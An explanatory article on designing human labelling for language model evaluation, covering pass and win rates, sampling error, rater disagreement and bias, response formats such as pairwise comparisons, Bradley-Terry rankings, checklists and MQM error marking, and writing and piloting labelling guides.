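# Human labels for scoring language model outputs: task design, number of labels, disagreement and cost

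## What a human-labelled metric measures

A human-labelled metric is a number that summarises people's judgements of a language model's outputs. People read the outputs and label them, for instance as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and an evaluator turns the labels into a score. Evaluators rely on people mostly where no answer key exists, such as when judging whether a summary is coherent or whether advice is useful to the person who asked for it. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new model is better than the old one, and buyers use them to choose between products.

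Suppose a team has to choose between two assistants, A and B. Assistant A has a true pass rate of 80%, meaning that a random member of the public it serves would have an 80% chance of judging a random one of its outputs "acceptable". Assistant B's true pass rate is 75%. The team doesn't know either rate and can only try to work out which assistant is better from some people's judgements of some outputs. The difference between one bad answer in five and one in four matters in practice, and it is easy to miss.

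### From a prompt to a metric

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model, and the model responds with an output. The team shows that output to a rater, a person who judges outputs, and the rater's recorded judgement is a label. An item is whatever receives the label, either one output or a pair of outputs to compare. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) also counts the instructions and the permitted answers as part of the item. This is sensible, since the same output can receive different labels under different instructions.

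When several raters label the same item, the team combines their labels into one item value, for example by taking the mean or a majority vote. The metric is usually the average of the item values. For single outputs it is a pass rate, the share of outputs that raters accept. For pairs it is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to the other's.

N is the number of items, and K is the number of raters who label each one. The label yᵢⱼ is 1 if rater j accepts item i and 0 if not. Under the mean rule, the value of item i is the sum of its yᵢⱼ divided by K, and the pass rate is the sum of the item values divided by N. A team that collects K = 3 labels on each of N = 200 outputs has 600 labels. An output that two of the three raters accepted has the value 2/3 under the mean and 1 under a majority vote.

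Variance measures how much a set of values spreads: it is the average squared distance from their mean. For yes-or-no labels with mean p it equals p(1 − p), which gives 0.16 for assistant A and about 0.19 for B. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one that comes from having only a sample. With one label on each of N independently drawn outputs, the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

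standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N).

At N = 100, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for A and 4.3 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is √(4.0² + 4.3²), or 5.9 points, which is larger than the five-point gap the team hopes to see. B would score at least as well as A in roughly one in five such studies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example with 100 true-or-false questions. A model with 52 right answers is not reliably better than one with 50, because the random choice of questions shifts a score by about five.

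### What the labels are for

In the A and B example, raters read and label the assistants' own outputs, and the pass rate comes directly from those labels. A new version of A produces new outputs, so scoring it requires new labels.

Labels can also serve as reference answers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical news site that wants a language model to spot comments that break its rules. Raters label a set of comments, and the model's label matches the raters' majority vote on 80% of them. This 80% is the model's accuracy, and the raters never judge the model's output. The team can reuse the labels for the next model. It can also keep the disagreement between raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) scores models either against the most common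 label on each item or against the whole distribution of labels. A wrong reference answer penalises a model for answering correctly, whereas a wrong label in a pass rate moves the score slightly.

The remaining use of human labels is to check an automatic judge, a program (usually another language model) that labels outputs in place of people. People and the judge label the same sample, and their rate of agreement measures the judge but does not directly measure A or B. Such checks tend to assume that the human labels are correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the gold standard and does not account for unreliable raters. The choice of human labels can determine which judge a team selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of outputs, and the judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than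 the one they chose after allowing for items with more than one reasonable label.

### Three targets behind one percentage

Suppose the team reports that 80% of A's outputs are acceptable. This figure could mean the average judgement of a population of raters, the share of outputs that most raters accept, or the share that are in fact correct. The same labels can give quite different estimates of these three quantities.

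Resnick and colleagues show how much the average judgement and the majority vote can differ. If 60% of raters would accept each item, the average judgement is 60%, but a large panel that votes on each item will accept nearly all of them, so the score approaches 100%. Majority voting discards the size of the majority. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), for example, a statement gets the value 1 whether 70% of participants agree with it or they split evenly.

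Scoring by majority vote instead of average judgement can change which system wins. Suppose raters agree on every output from system A, accepting 80% of them and rejecting the rest, while 75% of raters accept each output from system B. A leads by 80% to 75% on average judgement, but B leads by 100% to 80% on the share of outputs that a majority accepts. Both results are correct. Resnick and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen with any panel of more than one rater when a team wants to measure the average judgement but scores against majority votes.

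The right target depends on the task. The average judgement is the natural choice for jokes, tone or helpfulness, because each reader's reaction counts. Resnick and colleagues equate it with the average benefit to the population, and show that even one randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of it. A majority target suits a single decision that applies to everyone, such as whether a platform shows or hides an output. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff for such decisions as a policy choice, so it need not be one half.

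Factual correctness is a suitable standard for questions such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Disagreement between raters is noise here, and it is best to use biopsy results instead of labels. Without such evidence, labels are only a proxy for the true answers and can mislead. Resnick and colleagues imagine labels that are right on 90% of items. A perfect model would score 90% against them, but so would a model that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeated all the raters' mistakes and made an equal number of its own. No panel of finite size is guaranteed to give the same score as the true answers.

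Some tasks can be treated either as finding a correct answer or as measuring raters' average judgement. A platform may hold that its rules settle whether a post is "dehumanizing", so a split vote means the post is hard to judge. Or it may hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so and very dehumanizing if 90% do. Even when there is a correct answer, the average judgement can be the more useful target. For example, a hospital may consider it worse to miss a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have caught.

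An average judgement also depends on who the raters are. Resnick and colleagues warn that the estimate will be biased if the raters differ systematically from the population of interest. The choice of prompts matters too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report* announcement, two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The team choosing between A and B cares about prompts that users have yet to write, so it needs the second measure and has to accept its larger uncertainty.

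### Where the variation comes from

If the team reran its study from scratch, it would get a different number, partly because it would draw different prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and some samples are easier than others.

The model also adds variation, because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Differences between questions then contribute a variance of 1/12, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. In practice, the share from each source depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variance in originality to repeated sampling, but 34% of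 the variance in the quantity of output.

A human-labelled metric also depends on which raters the team happened to hire. Some are lenient, some are strict, and some read the instructions differently. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. An item may be ambiguous, or several labels may be right. Guerdan and colleagues separate such genuine differences from lapses of attention and from the arbitrary choice a rater makes when two options seem reasonable but the form allows only one.

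The last source is the steadiness of each rater. As Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, remarks, researchers measure people's agreement with themselves far more rarely than their agreement with one another. The few results vary a great deal:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat fell within one point of the original. Agreement between raters was only 0.33 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within one point out of five is a loose test, though, so the two results are not strictly comparable.
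- In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice, and the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.89.
- Shvets had one expert label the segments of three Sumerian myths three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Corrected for chance, the expert's agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had written the label scheme.

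This result suggests that when categories are abstract and there is a long gap between readings, a single label can be a poor record of what even a careful rater thinks. It is weak evidence about people who judge chatbots, because it comes from one person reading ancient myths.

### Random error and bias

All of this variation produces random error as long as it pushes the score up in some studies and down in others. More labels reduce it. If every item has its own K raters, drawn independently, the variance of the pass rate is

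σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × K),

where σ_b² is the between-item variance (how much items differ in their average label) and σ_w² is the within-item variance (how much labels on the same item differ). More raters per item shrink only the second term. More items shrink both.

Collecting more labels makes an average more precise but does not remove the disagreement behind it. If 60% of a population would accept an output, a thousand labels will give a figure close to 60%, but the population will still be split. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats this disagreement as a property of the item itself. The additional labels also need to come from additional people. If the same five people label everything, their personal leniency stays in the score however many outputs they read. Pandita and colleagues found that analyses which ignore this overstate the evidence for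 a difference between models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a similar problem with automatic judges. The error from the choice of judge does not shrink as items are added, so the usual 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often.

Bias is error in the same direction every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, compares it to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Suppose B writes longer replies and hurried raters mistake length for quality, raising B's pass rate by seven points to 82%, above A's 80%. With 100 labels for each assistant, the team would be unsure which was better. With 10,000, the two-point gap would be more than three standard errors wide, and the team would wrongly be confident that B was better. If the raters were too generous to both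 by the same amount, both pass rates would be wrong but the ranking would still be correct.

Raters' biases can be large. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Raters who agree with each other can still be biased, as Narayanan (2026) shows in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. The study used 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. An automatic judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Noise among the crowdworkers cannot explain this, because each one's ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with those of the rest of their panel. Their ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system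 had written it, so they were useless for ranking the systems.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the comparison is imperfect because the experts saw one another's scores before their second round, while the crowdworkers worked alone. Still, the number of labels was not the problem, because fifty crowdworkers instead of five would have produced a steadier average of much the same ratings.

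## The question put to the rater: ratings, comparisons, checklists and marked errors

A team can ask raters whether an output is acceptable, how good it is on a scale, whether it is better than another output, which items on a list it satisfies, or where its errors are. The choice affects how long each label takes, how often raters agree, and which decisions the team can base on the results.

The organisers of WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation, began in 2006 with ratings of adequacy and fluency, adopted comparisons in 2008 and replaced those in 2017 with scores from 0 to 100, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). Since 2021, the part of WMT that tests automatic metrics has relied on raters who mark individual errors. Much of the evidence on response formats therefore comes from translation, including translations by general-purpose language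 models such as GPT-4.

### Yes/no judgements and rating scales

In a yes/no task, the rater sees a prompt and one output and records whether the output is acceptable. The share of acceptable outputs is the pass rate. Rating is fast when the rater has a clear rule to apply. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates compared models' answers with the known correct ones. Each gave 3,600 labels in about six hours, or six seconds per label, and they rarely disagreed.

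When there is no known answer to check against, each rater has to decide how bad an output can be before it fails. A lenient rater and a strict one may notice the same flaws and still give opposite labels. A "pass" also covers everything from barely adequate to excellent, so the pass rate cannot distinguish between two models that almost always pass.

A rating scale can record such differences. The rater gives the output a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and the model's score is the mean rating. Taking the mean treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from 1 to 2 may separate a dangerous answer from a useless one, while the step from 4 to 5 separates two good ones. The mean also hides disagreement between raters. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to rate how well captions matched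 images. One caption received the ratings 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5. Its mean was 2.4, although two people thought it a perfect match.

Individual ratings are noisy because people use the numbers differently. The ratings of any two people in that study had an average correlation of 0.65, while the mean of all eight people's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the scores already in the dataset. Averaging can take many labels, though. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT's scores from 0 to 100 were reliable when each item received 15 or more. Experts' ratings are noisy too. In a dataset used in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), three language-processing specialists rated model outputs from 1 to 5, and the correlation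 between their ratings was 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Fewer categories usually mean higher agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people applied a five-level rubric with a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of about 0.5; the paper gives both 0.45 and 0.54. Merging the five levels into a yes/no label raised kappa to 0.68. Part of this gain is automatic, because raters who chose different levels on the same side of the yes/no cutoff no longer count as disagreeing. A team unsure how much detail it needs can collect five-level ratings and merge them later, but it cannot recover five levels from yes/no labels.

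### Comparing two outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees one prompt with two outputs and records which is better. The form may allow a tie, and it may ask how large the difference is. Song and colleagues, for instance, gave a translation two penalty points if it was much worse than its rival, one if it was worse and none for a tie. More often, evaluators report a win rate in which a tie counts as half a win:

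win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

*HEART* (2026) compared emotional-support messages written by language models with messages written by people. Raters preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called 17.4% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the models a win rate of 55.5%. The rate would be 56.7% with ties left out and 46.8% with ties counted as losses, which would make the models look worse than people. A win rate therefore means little unless readers know how ties were counted.

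Ties can make up a large part of the data. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters judged the two options equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. If the form had forced a choice, many of those labels would have been close to coin flips. Forcing a choice adds noise and hides the possibility that users don't care which system they get.

Agreement figures also depend on how ties are treated. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters compared 175 pairs of dialogues and agreed 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% with ties excluded. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar rise, from about 63% to 81%, in an earlier study of chatbot answers. These increases exaggerate the benefit of removing ties. Two people choosing at random agree a third of the time when there are three equally likely options and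 half the time when there are two, and dropping ties also removes many of the closest pairs. Corrected for chance, agreement in the dialogue study rose only from 0.19 to 0.30. Raters can still agree often when ties are allowed. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters followed a detailed protocol that offered two kinds of tie, and all three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items.

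The main weakness of a comparison is that it gives only a relative result. Take assistants A and B, with pass rates of 80% and 75%, and suppose that raters prefer an output only when it is acceptable and the other one is not. With ties counted as half, A's win rate is

½ + (0.80 − 0.75) / 2 = 52.5%.

Two much worse assistants, with pass rates of 30% and 25%, would produce the same win rate. A team deciding whether either assistant is fit for use therefore needs another question, such as a yes/no judgement of each output after the comparison. The rater has already read both outputs, so the extra question should take little time.

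### From comparisons to a ranking of models

Suppose the team adds a third assistant, C, and collects 100 comparisons for each pair. Raters prefer A to B 60 times, B to C 60 times and A to C 75 times. The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into one strength, π, for each assistant. In the form that Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, use, the probability that a rater prefers i to j is

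P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The best-fitting strengths are those that make the observed results most probable. One way to find them is to start with a strength of 1 for every assistant and update repeatedly:

new πᵢ = total wins of i / Σⱼ [comparisons between i and j / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

A has 60 + 75 = 135 wins, B has 40 + 60 = 100 and C has 25 + 40 = 65. In the first round the sum is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100 for each, so the strengths become 1.35, 1.00 and 0.65. In the second round A's strength is 135 / (100/2.35 + 100/2.00) = 1.46, and the same calculation gives 0.97 for B and 0.59 for C. The ratios soon stop changing. Only the ratios matter, so the team can set B to 1, which makes A 1.64 and C 0.61.

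| Pair | Observed preference | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 62.1% |
| B over C | 60% | 62.1% |
| A over C | 75% | 72.9% |

The fitted model reproduces each assistant's total wins but not the result of every pair. A's lead over B grows slightly because A did so well against C. Using results from other pairs in this way helps when some pairs have few comparisons, and it lets a team rank models that raters never compared directly.

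Leaderboards often show strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their strengths, so A is 86 points above B. Elo is also a method for updating ratings after every comparison. With a step size of 32, when two models rated 1500 are compared, the winner rises to 1516. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Bradley-Terry uses all the comparisons at once, so a team with a finished set of labels has little reason to use Elo updating. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, Bradley-Terry gave more accurate rankings than Elo on every type of dataset.

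Bradley-Terry assumes that one rating per assistant can explain all the preferences. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, every assistant would have 100 wins. Bradley-Terry would then give all three the same rating and predict an even split for every pair instead of 60 to 40, so the fitted preferences are worth checking against the observed ones. The ratings are also relative to the group, so they don't change if every assistant gets worse by the same amount.

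The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. For n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three models, 45 for ten and 120 for sixteen. At 100 comparisons per pair, ten models need 4,500 comparisons, whereas rating each model 100 times takes 1,000 ratings. Song and colleagues considered it impractical to compare every pair of translation systems, so they chose five pairs for each language direction. Comparing every model with one baseline takes only n − 1 pairs, but the difference between two other models then has to be estimated from two uncertain results instead of one.

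Ranking gets more comparisons out of each output the rater reads. The rater puts several outputs in order, and the team reports the mean rank or fits a Bradley-Terry model to the implied comparisons. An order of six outputs implies 15 comparisons, but they are not independent, because a rater who misreads one output can get five of them wrong.

The evidence on ranking is encouraging but weak. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) had five raters rank six model outputs per question, and counted two raters as agreeing if their ranks for an output were no more than one apart. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. People who ranked at random would agree by this standard 44% of the time, and these kappas are not comparable with those for exact agreement. In Haak and Schaer's simulation, three rounds of ranking ten texts at a time recovered the true order about as well as 24 rounds of pairwise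 comparisons (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.92). Ranking took an eighth of the effort, if ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five comparisons. The simulation involved no human raters, who may well do worse when they have to remember ten long answers.

### Rubric checklists

A checklist replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. The rater sees an output and a list of criteria and records whether the output meets each one. The simplest score is the share of criteria met. A weighted checklist gives some criteria more influence:

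score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a checklist for medication advice gives a weight of 6 to the correct dose, 2 to a warning about other medicines and 2 to advice on when to see a doctor. An answer with only the correct dose scores 0.6, and an answer with only the other two scores 0.4. Without weights, the scores are 0.33 and 0.67, and the answer with the wrong dose wins. Even the weighted score gives that answer partial credit. If a wrong dose is unacceptable, the dose should be a requirement that the output has to meet before the other criteria count.

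Narrow questions can produce very high agreement. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports written by AI agents against criteria drawn from Wikipedia. One criterion for a report on early computer games concerned how players copied saved games to escape a character's permanent death. Two people with doctoral-level training independently labelled each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Before a third person settled their disagreements, Cohen's kappa was 0.841 across 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Those pairs came from only 12 reports, each with about 300 criteria.

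The raters had an unusually concrete task, checking whether a report stated a particular piece of knowledge. Abstract criteria are harder to apply, so breaking a vague quality into a list helps only if the items are less vague. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) gave physicians, health equity experts and consumers rubrics for finding bias in medical answers. Reliability was modest on one measure and generally poor on another, whether raters judged answers singly or compared them.

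High agreement on the items also does not guarantee a good total, because the way a team combines the items can matter as much as the labels. Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate the overall quality of 72 reports from 1 to 10, and used an automatic judge to label which criteria each report met. The share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings. A score that used the same labels but accounted for how the criteria related to one another reached 0.83.

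A checklist also does not measure qualities it leaves out. The *DRBench Pro* criteria cover what a report conveys, so a report could meet all of them and still be badly organised or contain invented claims elsewhere. When Furuhashi and colleagues gave checklists to automatic judges, many items did not bring the judges' scores closer to people's overall ratings, even though the items resembled criteria that people had written. The paper attributes this to inconsistency in the human ratings. Those ratings may instead have depended on qualities missing from the lists, and the data do not show which explanation is right. A practical safeguard is to ask for an overall rating as well. If outputs with full marks on the checklist keep getting low overall ratings, the list is missing something that matters to raters.

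### Marked errors

Instead of judging the whole output, a rater can highlight the places where it goes wrong. The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which professional translators use. For each error, the rater marks the span of text, chooses a category such as accuracy or style, and labels the error major if it significantly changes the meaning or minor if it does not. Kocmi and colleagues give the usual conversion:

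score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors.

By convention, a major error subtracts 5 points and a minor error subtracts 1, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7. The score also depends on length. If a passage with two major errors is repeated, the score falls from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse. Dividing the score by the number of words would correct for this, but not for double counting, since one grammatical mistake may affect two words and be marked twice.

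Error Span Annotation, which Kocmi and colleagues propose, is simpler. Raters mark errors as major or minor without choosing a category, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. The system's score is the mean of these overall scores. No formula converts the marks into a score, and they are there to make raters look closely before they choose a number.

Kocmi and colleagues compared Error Span Annotation with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator, using different raters for each method. The median time per passage, averaged over raters, was 34 seconds for Error Span Annotation and 49 seconds for MQM. Each method ranked 95% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, independent MQM study. Agreement between raters was higher with Error Span Annotation (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.28), but this comparison was unfair to MQM because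 the two sets of MQM raters had used different software and seen the translations in different orders. When some raters repeated their work two months later, Error Span Annotation was more consistent on one correlation measure (0.40 against 0.19) and MQM on the other (0.21 against 0.15).

Error marks are unstable. When MQM raters repeated their own work, only 29% of the errors overlapped at all with one they had marked the first time. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that marked spans are difficult to compare partly because raters decide both whether an error exists and where it begins and ends. Different groups of raters also mark very different numbers of errors. The earlier MQM study found 3.37 errors per passage, and the repeat found 0.53 in the same translations. The rankings still agreed, so MQM scores can order systems judged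 by the same raters, but comparing scores across studies is risky.

Raters may also notice an error without marking it. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters using Error Span Annotation gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time. Raters using MQM marked it 76% of the time. Error Span Annotation therefore works well for ranking systems, while MQM is better for a developer who needs to know what went wrong and how often. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), ratings improved when expert raters reviewed and corrected existing marks, whether a person or a program had made them.

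### Are comparisons better than ratings?

Direct tests only partly support the claim, made in many papers, that comparisons are easier and more reliable than ratings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for example, says that comparison "simplifies the cognitive task". The claim is plausible because a rater who compares two outputs does not have to remember what a score of 3 means.

Minni and colleagues had the same eight people answer ten questions in each of three formats. Rating a caption took 10.2 seconds on average. Choosing the better of two captions for one image took 9.5 seconds, as did choosing the better match from two images with captions. The results section reports no significant time advantage for comparisons, and several participants were slower at comparing, although the abstract calls comparisons faster. The paper also cites a study of paintings in which a rating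 took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. A comparison requires people to take in two things instead of one, so it saves time only if choosing a number is slow. With long chatbot answers, people spend most of the time reading, so a comparison could easily take longer than a rating.

A team that only wants to know which of two models is better needs two ratings to cover the same pair of outputs as one comparison. In the caption study, the two ratings would take about 20 seconds and the comparison 9.5. Comparisons lose this advantage when the team has many models, because it can reuse each model's ratings to compare it with every other model.

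People in the caption study also agreed more often when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Minni and colleagues converted each person's ratings into an order, ignored ties, and found that two people agreed on 85% of the resulting pairs. In direct comparisons, they agreed on 95% of pairs with different images and 90% of pairs with the same image. The 95% figure is high largely because the questions were easy, since the paired items differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale. The same-image pairs differed by an average of only 1.16 points, which makes the 90% more impressive. However, ten questions and eight people are too few to establish a general rule.

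Song and colleagues ran a larger test with professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three formats: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a plain comparison without error marks. The researchers then converted all the labels into preferences or ties and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

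| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% in both |
| MQM, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% |
| Plain comparison | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% |

Asking raters only which of two translations was better was barely more reliable than having them judge one translation at a time. The clearest gain came when raters saw two translations together and also marked the errors. The rate at which they consistently marked the same error in both translations rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. Seeing the outputs together appears to help because raters notice more, and asking only for a preference loses much of that benefit. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest on the shortest passages, so comparisons of long outputs may be less reliable.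 The one-at-a-time labels were collected a year before the others, so changes in the raters may explain part of the difference.

Song and colleagues estimate that the plain comparison costs about a third less than MQM. It also showed a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of systems, compared with six for each of the MQM formats. All three formats gave the same order for every pair but one, and the plain comparison showed no significant difference for that pair.

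Neither ratings nor comparisons remove disagreement about responses to open-ended chatbot requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 model outputs and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. The prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, had many good answers. Raters often disagreed in both formats, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options. Comparing two answers does not resolve disagreement if raters want different things from an answer.

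### Matching the format to the decision

When choosing a format, the team should first consider what it will do with the result. Formats also combine well. Adding a yes/no question to a comparison is often the cheapest way to learn both which model is better and whether that model is good enough.

| Decision | Suitable format | Number to report | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model good enough to release? | Yes/no judgement | Pass rate | Raters draw the line in different places |
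| Is the new version better than the old one? | Comparison with ties, plus a yes/no judgement of each output | Win rate with ties as half, and both pass rates | The win rate alone can hide two bad versions |
| Which of many models is best? | Rating scale, or comparisons of selected pairs | Mean rating, or Bradley-Terry strengths | Raters use the scale differently; strengths depend on the group of models |
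| Which of a few short outputs do people like most? | Ranking | Mean rank, or Bradley-Terry strengths | One misreading affects several comparisons |
| Does the output contain what the task requires? | Rubric checklist, plus an overall rating | Weighted share of criteria met | The list omits something important |
| What should developers fix? | MQM | Errors by category and severity | Slow, and raters mark different errors |
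| Which system writes better long passages? | Error Span Annotation | Mean score from 0 to 100 | The marks miss errors that the score reflects |

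## Instructions, pilots and the way outputs are shown

Two raters who notice the same flaws may still disagree because one takes "acceptable" to mean free of errors and the other takes it to mean good enough to use. A labelling guide, the written instructions that raters follow, is meant to prevent this. People also label the same text differently when its layout or what appears around it on the screen changes.

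### Writing the guide

Instructions first need to define the quality in observable terms, so that a rater can point to the words that justify a label. In *SHIJIANBENCH*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had raters score conversations between simulated investors and advisers built on language models. One score was for whether the investor talked logically, and the guide lists the conflicts that count against the investor, such as calling recent losses small when the portfolio has fallen more than 10% from its peak within three months.

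Each label needs an anchor, a description or example that fixes its meaning. In *Play Favorites* (2025), raters judged how focused an output was on the input, with "somewhat" meaning that roughly half of the output was relevant and "completely" meaning that every piece was. Gong and colleagues added whole conversations with their correct scores. In one, an investor claims to have sold everything while 88% of the money is still invested. The conversation gets 0 out of 2 for logic but 1 out of 2 for realism, which teaches raters to score the two separately.

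Borderline cases deserve the most space in the instructions, since raters seldom need help with obvious ones. For example, an investor's false statement does not count as a conflict if the investor gives a plausible explanation, such as having a second account.

### Rewriting "is this answer helpful?"

Suppose the team choosing between assistants A and B starts by asking raters, "Is this answer helpful?" A tenant has asked how to recover a deposit from a landlord who ignores emails. The assistant explains in a friendly tone what deposits are for and suggests "a formal letter", but doesn't say what to put in it. Raters could reasonably disagree about this answer for several reasons, and the guide can address each one separately.

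| Change to the question | Disagreement it should remove |
|---|---|
| Ask about the person who wrote the request | One rater already knows the answer and finds it useless; another imagines being the tenant |
| Ask whether the person could take the next step | One rater rewards the friendly tone, another the information |
| Put factual accuracy in a separate question, with the official deposit rules attached | Only some raters know that a deadline in the answer is wrong |
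| Choose "no" if the person would have to ask again | Lenient and strict raters treat half an answer differently |
| Add a borderline pair: "send a letter" fails; "send a letter demanding the deposit within 14 days" passes | Raters differ on how specific a step must be |
| Allow "cannot judge" | Raters guess when the request is unclear |

The finished question reads: "Could the person who wrote this request take the next step using this answer alone, without asking again? Choose yes, no or cannot judge. Ignore tone and length. Judge the facts in the next question." The tenant's answer fails under these rules.

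### Testing the guide on a pilot

People who write a guide know what they meant, so they are badly placed to find its gaps. A pilot finds them by having several raters label the same small sample independently. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used a three-phase version for seven labelling tasks, with ten professional raters:

1. All ten raters labelled about 50 items from each task, and the researchers looked for disagreements that came from unclear rules.
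2. The raters submitted questions about categories and borderline cases. The researchers gave everyone the same answers and revised the guide.
3. Five of the ten raters labelled each of the 1,500 items in a task, without seeing one another's labels.

The pilots took about 3,500 labels, adding less than 7% to the 52,500 in the main round. Agreement in the main round still varied widely. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several raters, was 0.84 for sorting billing records into 31 categories and 0.39 for a two-way decision about medical privacy. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to genuine difficulty. They may be right, but their protocol did not include a test of the revised guide before the main round, so an unclear new rule could have gone unnoticed.

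Gong and colleagues repeated their pilot until agreement was stable. Domain experts first corrected the draft guide. Two raters then labelled a pilot set independently, and the team reviewed their disagreements and revised the guide before each repeat. Experts settled the disagreements left in the main round, and two newcomers labelled a sample to check that the guide worked for people who had not helped to develop it. Each repeat of a pilot should use new items, because raters remember the ones they have discussed and would agree on them more often even if the guide were no better.

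Disagreements are only useful for revision once the team has sorted them by cause. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, show what can happen without rounds of discussion between raters, which their class schedule did not allow. Twenty-four language students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing a feeling, a judgement of a person or an appreciation of a thing. Depending on the category and the subject of the talk, chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.04 to 0.54. The causes called for different repairs:

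- **Lapses.** One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as neutral. A second look would fix this, and a new rule would not.
- **Wrong target.** In "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student saw a judgement of people and the other an appreciation of the years. The guide should tell raters to identify what the speaker is evaluating before they choose a category.
- **Implied meaning.** The guide did not specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied.
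- **Long sentences.** Two students each labelled a different clause. Here the item needs to change, by splitting the sentence.
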